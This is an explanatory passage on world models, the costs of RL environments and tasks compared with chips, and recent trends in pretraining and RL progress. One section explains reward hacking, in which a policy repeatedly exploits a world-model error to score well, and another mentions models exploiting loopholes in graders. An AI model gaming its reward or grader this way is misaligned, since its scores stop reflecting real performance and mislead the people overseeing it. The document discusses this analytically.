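Much of what the world model Ropedia W0 learned came from video of people. After this training, the smaller of its two versions predicted another humanoid's camera view better with 1% of that robot's recordings than a general video model did with all of them. Liu and colleagues also used the world model as the starting point for a robot policy, which averaged 56.7% progress on a real task, compared with 33.3% for the same design with an ordinary starting point.

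Car companies also want world models for testing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adapted Genie 3 for driving in February 2026, according to *Genie (AI model)*. A generated street could contain a child running out between parked cars, which a company can't stage safely and its cars rarely record. But predictions about rare events are the hardest to check. If a serious crash happened once in ten million miles, a company would have to drive about 100 million miles to compare the predicted crash rate with ten real crashes.

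### Shortages that world models leave behind

World models turn video into environments, but they use a lot of computing power. Dreamer 4's model produces about 21 frames a second on one NVIDIA H100 data-centre chip. The simulated ANYmals that learned to walk on stairs made about 147 million decisions in under 20 minutes on a workstation graphics card. At 21 a second, the same number would take 81 days. Running many rollouts in parallel would reduce the gap, but an accurate hand-written simulator will usually still be much faster, so world models make most sense where nobody can write one.

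Tasks that involve touch are an obvious candidate, but video contains little information about touch. The roboticist Martin Hebert points out in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) that picking up a coffee mug involves the shape of the mug, the movement of the hand and the contact between them. Video may also miss small differences in size. Ropedia W0's pictures are 640 pixels wide, so if a picture covers 64 cm of table, each pixel covers a millimetre. A part that is half a millimetre too wide for its hole then looks as if it fits.

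A world model will also predict success too often if most of its training recordings show people succeeding. Hafner and colleagues chose half of their training examples because they showed the player completing a task, but they did not use those examples to train the part of the model that learns how the game behaves. Liu and colleagues left failed grasps in their test recordings to check whether a model could predict failures.

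Reward hacking makes such mistakes more serious. If a world model occasionally predicts that wood in the inventory turns into a diamond, a policy could learn to open and close the inventory until this happens. It would score well in the world model but get nothing in the real game. A programmer can find and fix the faulty line in a conventional simulator, but a world model has no such line, so the remedy is usually more recordings or a restriction on the policy. Dreamer 4's training penalizes the policy for straying too far from the actions that people took, which limits exploitation but probably also makes it harder to discover anything new.

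World models mostly move the bottleneck from writing the rules of each environment to getting recordings that include failures and physical contact, enough chips to generate the frames, and real trials to find out which predictions are wrong. This may still be worthwhile for tasks like driving and housework, because the recordings can be used for many tasks, while a hand-built scene can be used for only a few.

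### Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and what to predict

Researchers don't agree on what a world model should predict. Some use the term for a program that generates video, while others use it for one that predicts a more abstract description of the world. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to the 1960s and finds that its definition is still unsettled.

O'Brien reports that Fei-Fei Li, who founded the world-model company World Labs, divides the field into three groups. Renderers produce convincing pictures, but robots can't reliably learn much from them. Simulators represent the physical structure of a world accurately enough for training, and planners predict what an agent should do. Li argues that a beautiful video of a fire may show something physically impossible, and that a model has to learn how objects respond to force as well as how they look.

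World Labs' product, Marble, generates 3D scenes that users can explore and edit. A wall in such a scene has a fixed position, so it doesn't drift when the camera turns away. The objection is that an object's shape doesn't determine how a drawer slides or how heavy it is. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also argue that Genie's worlds are much more dynamic because the model creates them frame by frame. World Labs' approach seems better for finding a way through a building, but its advantage is less clear for folding clothes. In September 2026 the chip maker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares, according to 喻.

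Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, wants a world model that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. He favours predicting abstract states over predicting pictures. A driver needs to predict whether the car ahead will brake, but not how every leaf beside the road will move. A network trained to predict the leaves uses capacity on details that are unpredictable and irrelevant to driving.

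Dreamer 4 provides some evidence against LeCun's argument. Its network learned to predict compressed frames that it could decode into full pictures, and policies built on that network imitated people better than policies built on Gemma 3. Predicting visual detail therefore taught the network something useful, at least in a game with simple, blocky pictures. Errors in predicted video are also much easier to spot than errors in abstract predictions, because people can watch or play the video and notice when a wall appears from nowhere. LeCun's argument is strongest for long plans, where a picture-based model has to predict thousands of frames that hardly affect the decision.

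### Clune's self-made environments

In all these projects, people still decide what the agent should practise. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed that AI should take over that job. His "AI-generating algorithms" would learn their own network designs, learning methods and training environments. His main argument was that learned components had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, and he expected the same to happen to the rest of the process.

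POET, an early experiment by Clune and colleagues, generated obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The program changed existing courses at random, kept new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard, and tried walkers from one course on the others. Some walkers crossed courses they could not learn by training on them directly. But the courses contained only a few kinds of obstacle, a limit that XLand's generated games later shared.

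Language models and world models remove much of that limit because they can generate things their designers never listed. SIMA 2 comes close to what Clune described. Gemini proposes tasks and scores the agent's attempts, and the agent trains on its own experience, including in worlds that Genie 3 generated. But mistakes by the task writer, the grader and the world model can reinforce each other, with no fixed rules to expose them.

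*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes an approach that keeps a conventional physics engine. Google's model had to make Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, open a rubbish bin by stepping on its pedal and throw away a drinks can. The model built a copy of the bin, including its moving parts, in MuJoCo and practised on it. It can also build such copies from a robot's camera feed, a video of a person or a sketch on paper. MuJoCo computes the physics from tested equations, so the most likely errors are in measurements such as the pedal's stiffness, which a few tries on the real bin can correct. A person still chose the bin and the task, whereas Clune's proposal would leave those choices to the AI.

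## The cost of environments compared with the cost of chips

When a model can build simulated objects itself, such as a working rubbish bin, part of the cost of an environment becomes a cost of computing. But AI companies still pay people for most environments and tasks, and since 2025 enough prices have become public to compare this spending with spending on chips. Before then, people arguing about whether environments or chips mattered more had to rely mostly on history.

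### Datasets, algorithms and eighteen years

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 Edge essay by the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, compares six famous advances. It lists how many years before each advance the main algorithm first appeared and the main dataset became available.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
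| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DQN plays Atari, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets may have been what held these advances back, and that the algorithms were often lying unused in old papers.

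His counting method favours that conclusion. He dates each algorithm from an early ancestor, but each dataset from roughly the version the winning program used. He counts DQN as 23 years old because it is a variant of Q-learning, although its combination of methods dates from 2013. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014. If he had dated these two algorithms the way he dated the datasets, neither would be more than two years old.

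The sample is also small, and because he drew it from the "most publicized" advances of thirty years, it contains only datasets that worked. It could not include a collection like OpenAI's Universe, which had a thousand environments and produced very little.

The comparison leaves out chips. IBM designed special chips for Deep Blue, so it is odd to treat a book of 700,000 recorded games as the key input. Deep networks made large gains in image recognition in 2011 and 2012, once researchers trained them on graphics chips. Those gains came two or three years before GoogLeNet, and the ImageNet pictures came four years before it. By Wissner-Gross's test, chips would look at least as important as data.

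### Ideas that suit the chips

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that chips can be the bottleneck. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the essential training method by the 1980s, but neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, and ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another and spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and films, could do the multiplications in parallel. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

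Hooker worries that specialised AI chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. Capsule networks, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an alternative to the usual way of generating text. Nobody knows whether either idea would have won on other hardware, and Hooker concedes such questions are hard to answer.

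Progress with an environment also depends on how well it runs on available chips. Walking robots made fast progress partly because graphics chips can efficiently run thousands of copies of a rigid-body physics simulation at once. But a mismatch between an idea and the available chips is much harder to fix than a missing environment. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new generation of chip at $30 million to $80 million, and the time at two to three years. A copy of a website for training agents costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis.

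Kevin Lu, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that language models owe their success more to the internet's data than to the transformer, the network design nearly all of them use. According to Barber and Denain, Lu has also argued that producing enough RL environments is one of the main challenges for further progress.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) gives Lu some support. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. Better data cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

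Even the oldest recipe used a transformer and even the oldest data came from the web, so the experiment measures later improvements to both, not how well language models would have worked without either. Patel and Han also think model research was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure. Careful text selection probably matters less for large models, since they have room to learn from almost everything.

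### What a task costs

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices put a single task at $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, a complex software task costs $20,000. A detailed copy of a product like Slack, the workplace chat program, can cost around $300,000, far more than a copy of a simple website. A lab that wants a task or environment to itself pays four to five times as much as one that shares it with competitors.

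These prices have to cover expert labour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October. At that rate, $2,000 buys five hours of a lawyer's time and leaves nothing for the software or for checking the result.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing for each task as follows. An attempt at a difficult task would soon run to about 500,000 tokens. xAI was charging customers $15 per million tokens for its Grok 4 model, which makes $7.50 per attempt. A lab makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run and uses the task in five runs:

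$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for 2026. With the 100,000 tokens they considered typical in August 2025, the cost is $480. The price they use for computing is also debatable. They use what customers pay because a lab could have sold the same computing, but the real cost is lower if the lab has chips it could not otherwise sell. Redwood Research puts the cost of one training run on a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, a wide range that includes the $480 estimate.

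If each task uses an estimated $2,400 of computing, a million tasks bought at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion and use $2.4 billion of computing. Erdil and colleagues argue that a lab would be foolish to economise on tasks, because bad ones waste the computing, which costs more. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from tasks that are generated automatically or written by large numbers of low-paid workers.

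The first point is sound, but spending on tasks doesn't have to rise in step with spending on computing. An input can be essential and still cheap, as spark plugs are for a car. The prediction was at best half right. Labs do pay lawyers $400 an hour, but DeepSeek and Microsoft also train on environments that models wrote, with some success. Mechanize, the company behind the prediction, makes environments by hand, so it stands to gain if labs buy fewer and more expensive tasks, as the article argues they should. The article also ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

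### A few per cent of the bill

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development, around $19 billion. The first figure is about 5% of the second, though the two are for different companies.

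Anthropic has since published much larger figures for computing in the documents for its planned share sale. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first version in October. An amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases through 2045, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. A billion dollars of environments would be 1.4% of that $70.7 billion.

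This comparison understates the relative cost of environments, because most of those chips may serve customers. If a tenth of the $70.7 billion went to reinforcement learning, a billion dollars of environments would equal 14% of that amount. Anthropic may also spend far more on environments now than it discussed in 2025, but its spending isn't public.

The sellers' revenues suggest a similar scale. Mercor hires experts to write tasks and judge models' work, and in July 2026 it bought the environment builder Deeptune, according to Riley (2026), *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year.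 That is less than 3% of what Anthropic alone owes for the coming year, and Mercor sells to most of the leading labs. SemiAnalysis believed in January that Mercor's rival Surge was earning close to $1 billion a year. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). All these sums include other kinds of training data, so spending on environments alone must be lower.

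### How a small expense can be a bottleneck

It is tempting to conclude that an input which takes 5% of the money can't be what holds progress back. A simple model shows when that is right. Let $T$ be the number of good tasks, $C$ the amount of computing and $P$ the resulting progress:

$$P = T^{a}\, C^{1-a}$$

If a lab can buy as many tasks and as much computing as it likes at steady prices, it gets the most for its money by spending a share $a$ of its budget on tasks. A lab that chooses to spend 5% on tasks is then acting as if $a = 0.05$. With that value, doubling the tasks raises progress by 3.5%, while doubling the computing raises it by 93%.

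But suppose $a$ is really 0.5. Doubling either input would then raise progress by 41%, and doubling the tasks would cost a nineteenth as much, so every lab would want to double the tasks. If labs still spent only 5% on tasks, it would have to be because they couldn't get more good ones.

There is some evidence of a shortage of expert work. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's only obstacle to earning more was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Checking a million tasks for two hours each would take 2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. Any large lab could afford their wages, but would find it much harder to recruit 1,000 people who can spot a loophole in a grader before a model exploits it. A lab may not discover that it hired the wrong people until it has wasted a training run. Mercor's revenue also grew by 70% in a year, while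 OpenAI's spending on research computing was due to roughly double. This would be consistent with the supply of expert work growing more slowly than the supply of chips.

Other evidence suggests that environments are sold in an ordinary competitive market. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling them, and thinks Anthropic deliberately buys from many of them to push prices down. Mercor keeps only about a third of its revenue after paying its contractors, less than a company with a monopoly on something scarce would keep. Labs can't get chips on demand either. Data centres take years to build, and companies sign contracts that run for decades to secure them. So the supply of tasks may well limit progress more than chips do for some kinds of work, such as legal or medical tasks that need expert graders, without doing so overall.

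### Ten thousand years of tasks

In June 2025 Barnett and colleagues, the same three people from Mechanize, estimated how many tasks a lab would need for RL to use as much computing as pretraining. They started from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take a person 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of nonstop work. The RL stage used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and a large pretraining run uses around $6 \times 10^{26}$, a thousand times as many. A thousand times as many tasks would take a person about 6,000 years, and they call 10,000 years the right order of magnitude.

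They compare this with the effort behind the video game Grand Theft Auto V or the operating system Windows Server 2008. The effort on those projects was presumably counted in working years. Six thousand years of round-the-clock work is about 50 million hours, or 25,000 working years, so the task would be somewhat larger than the comparison suggests.

The cost of fifty million hours of tasks would depend on how long each task is. Those hours could be 600 million five-minute problems or about 6 million tasks that each take a full working day. At $1,000 each, the day-long tasks would cost about $6 billion, which is a large sum even for a leading lab but less than a tenth of what Anthropic owes for computing in a single year.

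The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a lab would use each task as sparingly as DeepSeek did. A lab that makes 256 attempts at each task instead of 64 needs a quarter as many tasks. According to *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, xAI used nearly as much computing for RL as for pretraining on Grok 4, which came out a month after the estimate. xAI probably didn't have thousands of years of tasks by then. It probably used far more computing on each task than DeepSeek did, and may have wasted much of it, as Erdil and colleagues warned.

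Many labs still used far less computing for RL than for pretraining. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much computing for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google had probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These labs could increase their RL computing many times over before it matched pretraining, and they would need more tasks to do it well.

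### Better environments and the trend

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in September 2025 that even if labs got much better environments, AI progress was unlikely to become faster than its existing trend. He reasoned that the steady trend comes from many separate advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Better environments were already part of that trend, which would have flattened without further improvements. Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning, starting with AlexNet, and the pretraining of language models.

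Greenblatt still thought it reasonable for a company to spend a twentieth of its money on environments. For the largest companies, this could easily be $1 billion, enough for 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000. His argument is about the rate of progress, and later data partly conflict with it. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist found that, on an index combining many benchmarks, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, as did Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up because they started doing RL on a large scale. If so, RL can raise a company's rate of progress above its earlier trend, but perhaps only once.

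Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI ability around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training had not focused on conditions like these. This is roughly what one would expect if the gains depended on which environments the labs had, although models that think for longer before they answer also arrived in the same months.

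Greenblatt thought the situation might change if models could build good environments for themselves, with people only making suggestions. He guessed that a new class of environments takes engineers a few days to build. A model would therefore need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in "maybe like 3 years", or around September 2028.

Greenblatt's guess now looks too slow. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time for this length had fallen from seven months to about three and a half. If Greenblatt assumed roughly the older pace, the same growth would take 18 months at the newer one and arrive around March 2027. DeepSeek's agent-built environments appeared within three months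 of his post, and Microsoft's Echoverse later came close to the arrangement he described.

Greenblatt did specify high-quality environments, however, and the evidence on quality is mixed, since training in Echoverse helped only modestly on live websites. The time-horizon measure may not settle the matter either, because the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models can already build ordinary business software to practise on, about two years before Greenblatt's date, but nobody has shown that they can build practice environments for work whose quality is hard to grade.

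### One bit per attempt

More computing may also buy less from RL than it does from pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token tells the model something, about 3 bits for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it passed. If it passes with probability $p$, the result carries at most

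$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when the model passes half the time and 0.14 bits when it passes one time in 50. An attempt in the first reasoning models ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and one at the hardest current tasks can exceed a million. Ord concludes that RL offers a thousand to a million times less information for the same computing.

At Erdil and colleagues' prices, each 500,000-token attempt costs $7.50 and yields at most one bit if it is graded only as pass or fail. In pretraining, the same number of tokens would carry about 1.5 million bits. Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, not measurements of what models learn. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit, and knowing whether a repair worked may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a web comment. He expects the low yield to make models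 narrow, improving mainly at whatever the labs trained them on.

DeepSeek's results fit that expectation only in part, because skills carried over from its generated tasks but not from coding and search. If Ord is right, better tasks and more computing can partly substitute for each other. A model learns more per chip from a task at the right difficulty with an informative grader, so a lab short of good tasks needs more chips to teach its model the same thing.

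### Faster pretraining in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that bear on whether environments are now the main limit. For 13 models since GPT-3.5, it reported the log-perplexity of the base model, before any RL, on a fixed sample of its own code. This is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that $L$ fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token had been rising by about 2% a year and was now rising by 17%.

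OpenAI made its fastest progress in years on pretraining, which uses text and needs no environments. If environments were the only thing holding AI back, OpenAI would have gained little from that work.

The speed-up may be less remarkable than it looks. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, and had two years of accumulated research to apply at once. SemiAnalysis's January report that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems supports this reading. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of code was small.

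The earlier part of the record supports the case for RL. Mowshowitz points out that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. That fits SemiAnalysis's account that OpenAI's gains came from further training on an old base model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Much of the difference came from RL.

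Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the same kind of curve for Anthropic's models and stressed that it leaves out the RL stage. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of ability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. One possible reason is that better base models need more or better RL tasks before the improvement shows. METR tentatively suggests another, that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer. OpenAI's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

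### An hour of robot data

For robots, the comparison between the two costs probably goes the other way. Companies rarely publish what an hour of recording costs, so any comparison needs assumed prices. If an operator, a robot and their workspace together cost $30 an hour, and only a third to a half of that time yields usable data, as the Beijing team leader Fu Jinlong reports, a usable hour costs $60 to $90. An hour from a person wearing a camera might cost $10, the figure assumed earlier.

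Generalist's training system can process about 60,000 hours of recordings a day, but the company hasn't said how many chips this takes. If it uses 1,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a day of training costs $72,000, or $1.20 for each hour of recordings. Recording an hour of teleoperation would then cost 50 to 75 times as much as training on it once. By contrast, the computing for a $1,000 software task costs 2.4 times as much as the task itself.

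Training repeatedly on the same data narrows the difference. After ten passes, the chips would cost $12 per hour of data, slightly more than the camera recordings but still far less than teleoperation. This may be why Xiaomi's team ran short of computing power before it ran short of gripper recordings.

Ten million hours of teleoperation, near the low end of what the Chinese industry says it needs, would cost $600 million to $900 million at these prices. That is slightly less than Anthropic discussed spending on software environments in 2025, and about 1% of its computing bill for the coming year. Recording the data would still take most of a year, even with 10,000 robots.
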